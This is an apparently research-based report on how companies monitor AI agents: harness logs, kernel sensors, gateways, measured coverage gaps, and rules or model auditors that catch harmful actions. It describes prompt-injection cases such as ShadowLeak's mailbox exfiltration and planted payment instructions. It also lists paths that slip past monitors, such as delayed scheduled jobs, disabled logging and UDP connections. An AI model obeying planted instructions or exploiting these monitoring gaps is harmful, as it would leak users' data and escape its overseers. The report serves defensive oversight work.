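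Revoking the tokens ended the thieves' access, but they kept the data. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen support cases, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

Cloudflare now recommends alerts for large exports and for logins from unfamiliar places, though it admits that logs of traffic between two outside providers can be hard to capture. It also recommends restricting each integration to known network addresses. With that restriction in place, Salesforce would probably have refused the login on 12 August without anyone having to read the log that night.

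## The case for monitoring inside the agent and on its machine

An agent on a laptop can do many things that no gateway or SaaS application records. Suppose the account manager asks her assistant to check the renewal price for customer C-4471. The assistant fetches the record from the CRM, saves it as `C-4471.csv`, and runs a Python script from a colleague to compare it with the contract. The CRM can log the lookup, but saving the file and running the script need no web traffic, so the web gateway has nothing to inspect. Neither step goes through the agent gateway either.

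A monitor on the laptop can record all of these steps and the reason for them. The harness holds the account manager's request, the model's replies and every tool call, whereas the CRM receives only a lookup. The harness can also stop a command before it runs.

A sensor on the endpoint (the machine where a program runs) can monitor agents only on machines the company controls, and even there it misses actions it has no probe for, as Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) found in *guardscope* when they tested a kernel-level control. CrowdStrike, which sells security software for laptops and servers, therefore overstates the case when it calls the endpoint "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility".

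A company can monitor the harness, the operating system or both. In harness monitoring, the agent's own program checks and records each step. System monitoring uses sensors in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files, start other programs or connect to servers.

### What the harness records

Anthropic documents harness monitoring in detail for Claude Code. The harness gives each prompt an identifier and attaches it to every event until the next prompt. If the account manager's assistant were Claude Code with full logging, a simplified log of her task, without the step that saves the file, would be:

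```
10:14:02 prompt=7f3a user_prompt   "Check the renewal price for C-4471"
10:14:05 prompt=7f3a tool_decision get_customer  accept  source=config
10:14:06 prompt=7f3a tool_result   get_customer  C-4471  success
10:14:12 prompt=7f3a tool_decision Bash  accept  source=user_temporary
10:14:19 prompt=7f3a tool_result   Bash  "python check_price.py C-4471.csv"  success
```

An investigator can trace both tool calls back to the account manager's request. The `tool_decision` events come from the harness's permission check. `user_temporary` means she clicked "Yes" when the harness prompted her about the script. `config` means the lookup went ahead without a prompt. The investigator can't tell from the log whether that was due to a company policy or her own choice weeks ago to stop being asked about that tool.

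By default, Claude Code leaves out most of this detail. It redacts prompts and tool arguments, and it records tools from user-added MCP servers only as `mcp_tool`. The log would then show that some MCP tool succeeded, without naming the CRM or the customer. An administrator can turn the details on, but this reduces privacy about as much as a decrypting proxy does. Niemi reports in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* that Cowork exports the same types of event and includes the details automatically.

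Claude Code can also export traces, a feature still in beta. A trace is a tree of spans, which are timed records of single steps in a task. The prompt is at the top, with the model requests and tool calls below it. Each tool call has one span for the wait for permission and another for the action.

Traces could also help other monitors group the calls from one task, now that MCP has no session identifier. When tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's API, it adds a trace identifier to its HTTP requests to MCP servers. An agent gateway could log this identifier.

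### Checks before and after a tool call

Some harnesses offer hooks, which are points where the harness passes a step to another program and waits for its decision. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for laptops and servers, uses hooks to scan the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response. If the contract contained a hidden instruction to the model, Defender could detect it in the document store's response and block the agent's next action. An administrator can instead choose audit mode, in which Defender raises an alert and lets the action continue.

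This feature is in preview and supports only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line program. The independent analyst Miller (2026), in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, calls this range narrow but important. Microsoft says that Defender checks the agent at these points and does not monitor its process continuously. The hooks do not cover what the Python script does once the harness has started it.

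### What the kernel records

Suppose someone had altered the colleague's script so that it also sent `C-4471.csv` to an outside server. The harness's log could look exactly the same, because the command and its success would not change. A kernel sensor could add these lines, again simplified:

```
10:14:05 connect  claude  203.0.113.20:443
10:14:12 start    python check_price.py C-4471.csv  (started by claude)
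10:14:13 open     C-4471.csv  (by python)
10:14:14 connect  python  198.51.100.7:443
```

The first line, which records the CRM lookup, is as hard to interpret as a web gateway's record of an encrypted connection. The last line records the connection to the outside server. It doesn't prove that the script sent the file, but an investigator would want to know why a price check needed that connection.

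| | Harness log with details on | Kernel record |
|---|---|---|
| The account manager's request | Text of the prompt | Absent |
| The CRM lookup | Tool, customer number and success | A connection to the CRM's address |
| Permission | A rule or the user's choice | Absent |
| The script | Its command and success | The files it opened and its connections |

Toyoda and colleagues note that kernel records also include processes unrelated to the agent and do not identify the tool or the session. On a busy laptop, an analyst would have to find these four lines among those from the browser, the mail program and everything else running.

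Elastic, which sells a database for security logs, combines the agent's log with endpoint records. Its security team collects events from Claude Code and Cowork, and Niemi describes matching them to endpoint records by time and machine. The agent's log contains the request, and the endpoint log lists the processes, files and connections that followed. Niemi's account is useful evidence that a company can collect this data across its engineering teams, but Niemi doesn't report how often events are matched incorrectly. Mismatches could easily occur when two agents work on one laptop at the same time.

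### AgentSight

AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source research tool that makes this connection automatically. It uses eBPF, a technology that lets an administrator run small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel.

AgentSight collects two streams of data. The first contains the agent's messages to the model and the model's replies. AgentSight reads the messages before encryption and the replies after decryption by attaching probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL. This works even when a harness rejects the company's certificate, which would stop a web gateway from reading the traffic, as long as AgentSight has a probe for the harness's encryption library. The second stream contains kernel events, such as opening a file or starting a program.

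To match an event to a model's reply, AgentSight uses three clues:

- whether the agent, or a program it started, caused the event
- whether the event came within a short window (100 to 500 milliseconds) after the reply
- whether the reply contained the same filename, web address or command

In the renewal task, the model's reply would contain `check_price.py`, and moments later the harness would start a program with that name. AgentSight would link the reply to the program and follow the script's actions because its process descends from the agent's. A second language model would then read the combined record and assess whether the actions fit the request.

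Zheng and colleagues tested this on a coding agent they asked to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led to a web page where a hidden prompt made the agent send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal. This is one successful case, so it doesn't show how often AgentSight misses attacks or raises false alarms.

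The cost was small. Across three coding tasks, AgentSight increased running time by between 0.4% and 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%.

Its clues work poorly when an action happens much later. An agent could add a job to the computer's scheduler that runs an hour after the agent has finished. The scheduler did not descend from the agent, and the time window closed long before the job ran. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labeling the agent's activity when the agent sends a prompt to the model. If the agent writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any program that later opens or runs it.

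In one test by Bao and colleagues, an agent installed a scheduled job that opened a remote-control connection, and AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the original prompt. In another, AgentLoupe linked a command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had written into a file. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would miss both links because of its design, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine.

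The labels may also spread too far. If many programs read a labelled file, their harmless actions could appear to come from the agent. Bao and colleagues limit this with rules about when a program inherits a label, but they have not measured how often the labels are wrong. Both tools ran on Linux in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform on a Windows laptop.

### What endpoint products inventory

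A company has to find its agents before it can monitor them. Ordinary software inventories often miss agents because a developer may install one as a code editor extension. An MCP server usually appears as an entry in a configuration file, according to The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026), a promotional description of a Bitdefender product. Endpoint-security vendors now offer inventories that cover these extensions and configuration files.

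Microsoft says Defender can find more than 20 kinds of local agent on Windows and macOS, along with the MCP servers they connect to and any setting that approves actions automatically. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. If an employee runs Claude Code in fifteen folders on a laptop, the inventory lists one agent and doesn't show how many tasks are running.

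CrowdStrike (2026) says its Falcon Guardian product goes beyond an inventory by connecting prompts and tool calls to the system activity that follows, as AgentSight does. It does this only for "supported agents", which CrowdStrike doesn't name in the announcement. Straiker, a smaller vendor, says its product flags agents with unrestricted execution or excessive permissions (Help Net Security's *Straiker enables visibility and runtime protection for enterprise AI agents*).

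| Product | What it finds | Systems | What it records of agents' actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender (preview) | More than 20 kinds of agent, MCP servers, automatic approval | Windows and macOS | Detections at hooks, for two agents |
| CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian | Known and previously unknown agents | Windows, macOS and Linux | Prompts, tool calls and system activity, for supported agents |
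| Bitdefender AI Visibility and Control | More than 50 agents, 70,000 skills (add-ons for agents), MCP servers | Windows | None, only configuration |
| Straiker Discover AI | Agents, MCP servers, tools and unsafe settings | Not specified | Interactions, classified by risk |

Bitdefender's product could show the company that the account manager's assistant has a connection to the CRM. It would not record that the assistant had fetched C-4471, because it collects the scope of each connection but not prompts or the data transferred.

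### A common format for agent traces

A company that uses agents from several makers would want all their traces to use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording the activity of running software, is writing conventions for these names. They include fields for the agent's name, version and conversation. Recording the messages is optional because they may contain personal data (OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*).

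The conventions are still unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August they had the status "Development" and no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Field names have also changed, including `gen_ai.system`, which was replaced by `gen_ai.provider.name` (Greptime, 2026). An alert rule that searched for the old name would stop matching once an agent's developer adopted the new one.

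Support for OpenTelemetry can therefore mean less than a buyer expects. Claude Code sends its records through OpenTelemetry's standard protocol, but many of its events use Anthropic's own names, such as `claude_code.tool_result`. A security team would have to translate these names before applying one rule to every agent. Adding traces to a new agent framework also takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the results.

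### Whether to trust the harness's report

The main objection to harness monitoring is that the program under observation writes the record. A faulty or malicious harness could leave out a tool call or report a different one. Toyoda and colleagues treat a control's own records as claims and check them against data from a kernel sensor.

A company can reduce the risk of tampering through settings that employees can't change. In Claude Code, an administrator can fix the address that receives the logs, and the harness then removes any conflicting address a developer has set. But the administrator has to lock the settings that turn logging on and off separately. Otherwise, a developer or a settings file in a downloaded code project can disable logging.

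Logs can also stop by accident. Cowork runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited network access. Niemi warns that log exports fail silently if an administrator hasn't allowed the sandbox to reach the log server. A security team could catch this by comparing the harness's log with the endpoint inventory. If Cowork is running on the account manager's laptop but no events arrive, the team should investigate.

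The harness's maker can also change what the harness records. Claude Code briefly sent a separate safety event that could include the reason a check had refused a tool call, but Anthropic removed it. The remaining `tool_decision` event shows the refusal but not always which check was responsible.

### Agents on a provider's servers

Both methods require access to the place where the agent runs. The company can install a kernel sensor on its own cloud server to record the timer-driven renewal agent that runs there, but it can't do so on the servers of an AI provider or a CRM vendor.

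Providers can offer traces from their side instead. In October 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces from its API and from Managed Agents, which run on its servers (Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). These traces are useful as harness records, but the customer has to accept the provider's account of what happened, and the export doesn't provide an independent kernel record to check it against.

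A hosted agent may also need a separate setup, because settings on the account manager's laptop do not control logging for Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud. If she asks Claude for help in a shared Slack channel, Claude acts under the organisation's shared identity, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the log's user fields to find out who asked.

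## Which agent actions each kind of tool can see

A security product's log is poor evidence of what the product misses, because an action that never reaches the product leaves no entry. In November 2026, Toyoda and colleagues published guardscope, a framework that runs a fixed set of agent actions on a test system, uses a kernel sensor to record what happened, and compares that record with the log of the security control being tested. They found no earlier work that had measured agent controls this way.

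### Fifteen paths from decision to effect

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths through which a model's decision can change something. In the renewal task, the CRM lookup uses one path, a tool call over HTTP to a remote server. A call to an MCP server on the same laptop uses another. An agent's program can also write a file or open a network connection itself, start a second program, delegate work to another agent, or add a job to the computer's scheduler. Toyoda and colleagues compiled the list from real harnesses, using two AI models to propose and review entries, and it may not be complete.

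They also sorted existing products into eight placements, ranging from no control at all, through gateways and checks in the harness, to controls in the kernel. An action then has one of three outcomes. It is "checked" if it passes a point where the control applies its rules, whatever the control decides, "bypassed" if it takes effect without passing such a point, and "prevented" if something other than the control's rules blocks it.

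An agent gateway in front of the CRM checks the lookup of C-4471. If the price-check script contacts an outside server, that connection bypasses the gateway. The company's firewall can block it by refusing every connection that doesn't go through the gateway, but nothing checks what the script was sending.

In theory, a plain gateway checks one of the 15 paths, the harness's own permission system checks five, and a control in the kernel checks 13. Some outcomes depend on the setup. For example, a gateway checks an agent's request for an MCP "resource" only if its rules cover that kind of message.

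### What the controls checked in practice

The test set contained 15 actions: seven tool calls and eight other actions, which included file writes, new processes, direct network connections and access to credentials. Toyoda and colleagues replayed the same actions for every control instead of letting a model choose them. Before each run, the framework sent an action that the control had to refuse, and it began measuring only once the refusal appeared in the log. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would have appeared to miss actions.

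The table shows the results by class of action.

| Placement | Tool calls over the web | Tool calls on the same machine | Direct network connections | File writes, new processes, credential access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Gateway with forced routing | Checked | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | Checked | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
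| Harness permissions | Checked | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | Checked | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Policy engine inside the harness | Checked | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Kernel control (ActPlane) | Bypassed | Bypassed | One checked, one bypassed | Checked |

The gateway in these runs was the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Toyoda and colleagues tested agentgateway separately as a plain gateway. They repeated the plain-gateway test with a second harness and got identical counts, which suggests that where the control sits matters more than which harness is behind it.

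Under forced routing, the network refuses any connection that doesn't go through the gateway. This stopped both direct connections in the test, but the gateway's log contains no decision about either, so an investigator would have to look in the firewall's log.

Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system did not increase the number of actions checked, because the permission system already covered both kinds of tool call. Eight actions still took effect without being checked. The gateway did provide a second record of the web-based calls, written by a program outside the harness, which helps if the company doubts the harness's log.

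The eight actions the harness missed did not go through its dispatcher, the part that receives tool calls and applies permissions. A harness can check some shell commands and file writes. Claude Code, for example, checked the price-check script before running it. A harness that sent more of its own operations through the dispatcher would miss fewer actions.

### The gap between the kernel's view and a kernel product

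ActPlane, a research tool that enforces rules in the kernel, checked seven of the 15 actions. It allowed six and stopped one by killing a new process as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct connection, which sent a message over UDP, a simpler protocol than the one most web traffic uses.

That is far below the 13 paths a kernel control could in principle cover. A product can monitor only the kernel operations its developers have hooked. ActPlane's hooks did not cover the tool-call channels or UDP, though its documentation already listed the missing UDP hook. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so a company whose servers run different kernel versions might not be able to use it on all of them.

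Even a complete set of kernel hooks would miss some agent actions. A tool that only changes data in the harness's memory never involves the kernel, and a job the agent schedules for later becomes visible only if it triggers a hook when it runs.

The harness and gateway together checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane, which works in the kernel, checked seven of the remaining eight actions. Combined, they would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, all except the UDP message. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, but they did not run this pair on one machine, where the two products might interfere with each other or record the same action twice.

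No combination of gateways and harness checks would have the same effect. Five paths escape every placement outside the kernel:

- operations that the harness process performs directly
- connections through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs that the agent leaves for a scheduler
- background processes that continue after a tool call has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

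A company that relies on several gateways may therefore have several good records of the same calls and none of these actions.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool of the same name by replaying 190 simulated coding sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three systems that examine tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. All four performed about equally well when the agent broke the rule through a tool call, but ActPlane caught more of the violations inside scripts and programs that the agent had started.

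These figures are compatible with Toyoda and colleagues' findings. Zheng and colleagues chose their 38 rules from those that an operating-system control can enforce, such as "run the tests before committing code", and left out rules about the contents of files. ActPlane's 77% is therefore its success rate on problems suited to it, whereas some of the 15 actions in guardscope used channels that ActPlane doesn't monitor.

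Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap in a broader test, in which they gave an agent 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those. The actions it missed included file uploads and database changes inside a connected service, which its hooks did not cover. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

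### How much of an agent's work each path carries

Toyoda and colleagues count kinds of action, not how often agents perform them, so a control that misses three paths may miss most of one agent's work and almost none of another's.

A gateway that handles only MCP would miss nearly all of a coding agent's tool calls. *SWE-chat* (2026) counted 1,996,558 tool calls by coding agents with real users, and only 1.4% were to tools from MCP servers that the users had installed. *AgentLogs* (2026) found a similar pattern in 28.5 million tool calls by cloud agents on GitHub. File operations made up 39.9% of those calls and shell commands 37.4%, while operations on GitHub itself, such as commenting on an issue, made up only 3.8%.

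In an office assistant's basic renewal task, by contrast, all three tool calls go to business applications, and the company could send all of them through a gateway. A smaller share of calls goes through the gateway once the account manager asks the assistant to save files and run scripts. A company should measure coverage separately for each kind of agent, because an average over coding agents and sales assistants would not describe either accurately.

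### What these tests leave open

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over the web, tool calls on the same machine, direct operations by the harness, and direct network connections. Toyoda and colleagues derived the outcomes for the other 11 from the design of each placement. Their runs confirmed the derivation for the four tested paths, except where ActPlane lacked hooks. That exception shows that a product may fall well short of what its placement allows.

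"Checked" also doesn't mean that the control made the right decision. A gateway that allows everything would get the same score as one with a careful policy. The runs show that the controls can refuse an action, but a few refusals don't show how well they would stop a determined attacker.

Toyoda and colleagues did all the runs on Linux servers they rented and controlled, so guardscope has no results for agents that an AI provider or a SaaS vendor operates.

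### ShadowLeak and cloud-to-cloud connections

The best public evidence about hosted agents comes from a security flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a mode that works through many sources for several minutes and writes a report. *ShadowLeak*, published by the security company Radware in September 2025, describes how an attacker could make the Deep Research agent send personal data from a user's Gmail account to an outside server. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*, Radware confirmed that the attack no longer works.

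The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and read the mailbox over a connection between OpenAI and Google. Its built-in browsing tool then sent the data from OpenAI's servers to the outside server. None of this traffic crossed the company's network or the employee's laptop, so Radware concludes that secure web gateways, endpoint monitoring and browser policies cannot detect or stop such a leak.

ShadowLeak was a proof of concept, and Radware promotes a product for protecting agents, so the case is evidence of a blind spot, not of actual losses. But the conclusion doesn't depend on Radware's reputation, because a network control has to sit somewhere between the sender and the receiver, and here the company controlled nothing between them. Fixing one flaw doesn't change that. Radware (2026) described another flaw in ChatGPT, ZombieAgent, which again let data leave from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI fixed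 it in mid-December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary work, such as a hosted assistant's calls to the CRM and the document store. If an account manager approved the assistant's OAuth grant on a managed laptop, the approval page loaded in her browser, so her company's web gateway may have had one chance to block the grant. Such grants are already common among Nudge Security's customers, so this gap affects more than a few experimental agents.

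### When a provider sends the traffic back

A hosted agent's traffic can reach the company's network controls if the provider forwards it, as Microsoft does for Copilot Studio. The forwarding covers web requests, custom connectors and MCP connections, but an administrator has to turn it on. Without it, Microsoft says, the agents are "unmonitored network actors with unrestricted outbound access".

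Even when forwarding is on, it misses some agent traffic. Microsoft's list of unsupported traffic includes Bing searches, requests to some Microsoft databases, child agents, computer use and calls to the language model. Custom connectors that existed before the change also bypass the gateway until someone edits and saves them again. A security team that sees some agent traffic in the log could easily assume it is seeing all of it.

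Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a public beta in which the agent's main loop stays on Anthropic's servers but its tools run in a sandbox that the customer controls. The agent writes files and runs scripts in that sandbox, where the customer can force connections through its own proxy and, if it also runs the underlying machine, install a kernel sensor. The customer can then see much of what it would see if the agent ran on its own server. This only helps a company that builds agents on the service, not one whose account manager uses a finished assistant in her browser.

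*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for agent controls, takes a stricter view of agents that a SaaS vendor runs. It rates gateways, code inside the harness and kernel monitors as unworkable for them. Only hooks that the vendor builds into its own service would work, and they would have to hold each action until the customer's policy service responded.

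Makers of agent gateways disagree. Okta, for example, lists Salesforce's hosted agents among those its gateway supports. The two positions can be reconciled, because a gateway can check a hosted agent's calls to tools that the company has put behind it but receives nothing when the agent uses a tool that the provider built in. Errico also recommends controls on the company's own tools as partial coverage. Even a perfect gateway in front of a company's CRM would not have received ShadowLeak's outgoing request, because the browsing tool belonged to OpenAI.

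### What the provider records

For built-in tools, the company depends on the provider's records. OpenAI supplies logs to customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and its education version. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) says the logs will arrive within minutes. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says the logging platform keeps data for 30 days, so a company has to download the logs continuously to be able to investigate older incidents.

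Enkrypt AI, a vendor whose product reads these logs, says they include queries to connected applications and the results that come back. So they should show a hosted agent reading a mailbox. Investigating a case like ShadowLeak would also require every web address the agent opened, with the data attached to it, and a buyer should test whether the logs record this before relying on them. The logs don't cover applications that a company's developers build on OpenAI's API.

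Coverage can differ between two products from one provider. Anthropic can export activity records for Cowork on the web and on phones, but only after an administrator sets up a destination. Its session transcripts also cover Cowork on the web, but not Claude Code on the web. If an employee moved a coding task from her laptop to the browser version of Claude Code, her work there would not appear in the transcripts.

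### Five control points in four places

The next table combines these results with each approach's product documentation. "Measured" means Toyoda and colleagues compared the control with kernel records. "Documented" means a maker or outside researcher has described the coverage or gap. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the control works, but there is no published test or specific description.

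| Control point | Employee's device | Company's own server | AI provider's servers | Inside a SaaS application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Documented: traffic that leaves the device, with its contents if the program accepts the company's certificate | Measured: forced routing blocked direct connections | Documented: no tool traffic, unless the tools run in the company's sandbox | Documented: nothing by default, part of the traffic for Copilot Studio |
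| Agent gateway | Documented: tool calls sent to the gateway's address | Measured: tool calls over the web, and local ones if rerouted | Inferred: calls to company tools behind the gateway, but not to built-in tools | Documented: calls to tools behind the gateway, for Agentforce |
| Identity | Inferred: sign-ins and grants, often under the employee's name | Documented: requests for access by an agent with its own identity | Documented: requests for access, in preview for some providers | Documented: requests for access by Copilot Studio agents |
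| SaaS application's records | Documented: actions in that application, often under the employee's name | Inferred: the same, because the application receives the same requests | Documented: actions in that application, plus the provider's own session records | Documented: the vendor's log, with known gaps |
| Harness or machine | Documented: prompts, tool calls and system activity, for supported agents | Measured: tool calls in the harness, most other actions in the kernel | Documented: only what the provider exports | Inferred: nothing, unless the vendor offers hooks |

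All three measured entries are in the column for agents on servers that the company runs, so the evidence is strongest there and much weaker for employees' laptops and hosted assistants. The measured entry for the network is also narrow, because Toyoda and colleagues tested whether the network could block a connection, not whether a web gateway could read its contents.

An identity service also records less than the identity row may suggest, because it logs access but not the lookups that follow. It covers more places than a network proxy but fewer actions.

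Network coverage of laptops is improving. Microsoft's *How to manage the Internet Access profile* (2026) describes a setting that collects traffic from local agents, such as Claude's command-line program, while another vendor's gateway handles everything else. Microsoft's *Configure Web Content Filtering* (2026) describes a separate preview feature that lets administrators set different rules for agents and other programs, such as blocking DELETE requests only when an agent sends them. The feature works only on devices running Microsoft's client, because the gateway uses information from the client to classify traffic. The gateway might therefore still attribute an agent's actions in the account manager's own browser to her.

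### A test for the other places

A company could fairly easily extend the method of Toyoda and colleagues to laptops by running the same list of harmless actions with each harness its staff use, then comparing every control's log with the records of a system sensor on the laptop. Windows and macOS need different sensors from the Linux one in the study. The list should also include the 11 untested paths, since most of their "bypassed" and "checked" labels rest on analysis alone.

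A company can't install a sensor on the provider's machine, so it needs another record of what a hosted agent did. It can get one by controlling the systems that receive the agent's actions. It could create a fictitious customer in a test copy of the CRM, a dummy contract, a test mailbox and a small web server. A tester would then ask the agent to look up the customer, read the contract, email a summary to the mailbox and open a page on the server. The mailbox and server would provide independent records of the email and page request. The tester could then look for each action in the logs of the web gateway, agent gateway, identity provider, CRM and AI provider.

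*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes a suitable score, the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. It also gives a reason to include in the test an action that a control should refuse. In its example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and a person approves a changed version. A record of only the final email would omit the most informative part, so the tester should look for the refusal and the retry as well as the successful action.

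This test would settle most of the entries for AI providers and give a company a number to compare with a vendor's claims. It works less well for an agent inside a SaaS application. If the CRM's own agent reads a customer record within the CRM, the company cannot watch the receiving end, so its only evidence is the vendor's log, which is what the test is meant to check. The vendor, or an outside tester with access to its servers, would have to run the comparison.

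## Whether harmful actions can be recognised in time

A control can inspect every step of the renewal task and still miss a harmful action. Reading the contract and sending email are both part of the account manager's job, so if the contract is emailed to the wrong person, neither call reveals the harm by itself. To detect it, a monitor needs information about where the address came from or what the account manager asked for, and it has to detect it before the mail service sends the message.

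*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which a banking agent makes the same three calls, to read an inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the harmless run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice and the money goes to an account that appears in the transaction history. In the other run, an email contains a planted instruction to pay "the March difference", and the money goes to an account number that appears only in that email. The two transfers look alike to anyone who doesn't know what came before them.

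Researchers have tested rules that assess each call by its type, rules that track earlier actions, and language models that review what an agent is about to do.

### Rules on single calls

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that checks every tool call before it runs. A developer adds about ten lines of code to the agent, which then sends the details of each call to a central server and waits for permission. Rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments and the destination address. For example, a company could forbid the sales assistant to email anyone outside the company. This would stop the assistant from emailing the contract to strangers, but also from writing to customers.

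AgentGuard's rules can use the session's history as well as the current call, and it can refer a decision to a language model or a person. But Luo and colleagues report no test, so their paper doesn't show how many attacks it stops or how many harmless calls it blocks.

Kekatos and colleagues provide a better measurement of simple rules. They replayed recorded runs of GPT-4o through five general rules. The runs came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to hijack an agent. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting something, paying money or sending data out. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of these kinds.

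The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. The problem was clearest in the banking tasks, where they flagged 97.4% of attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because a banking agent's ordinary work is to move money. Kekatos and colleagues consider such rules suitable for choosing cases for human review, but not for blocking.

The rules often fired in time. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule first fired at the harmful call itself, which is still in time if the control holds the call until it has decided whether to allow it. Rule-based decisions are also fast enough. *AgentWall* (2026), which describes another rule-based tool, reports an average of 0.198 milliseconds per decision in a small test.

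### Rules that remember earlier actions

Kekatos and colleagues then changed the payment rule to flag a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data the agent had already read. For the payment rule alone, false alarms on harmless banking runs fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The sample had only 25 harmless runs, but in a pool of 700 harmless runs from many models, the change removed 75 false alarms.

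A similar rule for the sales assistant might flag any email to an address that the CRM has never returned. The obvious way for an attacker to evade this rule is to get the address into the agent's history. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line formatted like a directory entry, 94% of the flagged bank transfers passed as legitimate. They fixed this by trusting an account number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The fix didn't reduce detection or increase false alarms, but it wouldn't help if the attacker could change the data in the CRM.

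*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tracks the data itself. It runs each command that a coding agent proposes in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back the command's network requests. It records the command's requests to the operating system, translates them into simple actions such as "copy" or "upload", and checks these against a policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

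Suppose the company has labelled `C-4471.csv` as sensitive, and the agent copies it into `summary.txt`. Tether gives the new file the same label, so it blocks any upload of `summary.txt` to an outside site, even if it allowed the same command before the copy. The label survives any number of copies, including those a script makes. Tether could therefore stop the altered price-check script, which a harness log would show as a normal success.

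Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying runs from two benchmarks of software and system-administration work. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and raised false alarms on 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews proposed commands, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's policy added to its instructions, Auto Mode caught 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs. It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either setup.

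The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether can model every action. Tether can block background processes and database queries but can't yet follow data through them. Between 22% and 28% of the runs in each benchmark also required a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file was malicious, which can't be made using rules about data flows. Sistla and colleagues refined their policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on new tasks. They say that tracing slowed their experiments but give no figure for the delay.

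Many of Tether's 74 false alarms were reasonable. In 50 of them, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and a company might prefer that Tether ask the user to confirm such edits. Another 17 are harder to avoid, because the agent had run a broad search that opened sensitive files, whether or not it used their contents.

### A language model that audits selected steps

A second language model can compare an action with the request behind it. To save money, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, use one only for selected steps. Inexpensive rules pick out risky pending actions, including sequences such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. The auditing model then receives the action, the task and the agent's recent steps, and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. After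 one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the framework flags the run, blocks the action and stops the agent.

In the renewal task, the rules might pass over the CRM lookup and select the email for the auditor. The auditor could then notice that the outside address came from a paragraph in the contract and that the account manager had asked for a summary to be sent to a colleague.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, of which 81 were unsafe. The framework caught 72.8% of the unsafe runs and flagged 5.9% of the safe ones. Auditing every action caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs, but it flagged 11.8% of the safe ones and used more than three times as many tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which also served as the auditor, had studied mistakes on training runs and rewritten the selection rules and audit instructions. Without that step, the framework caught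 only 37.0% of the unsafe runs.

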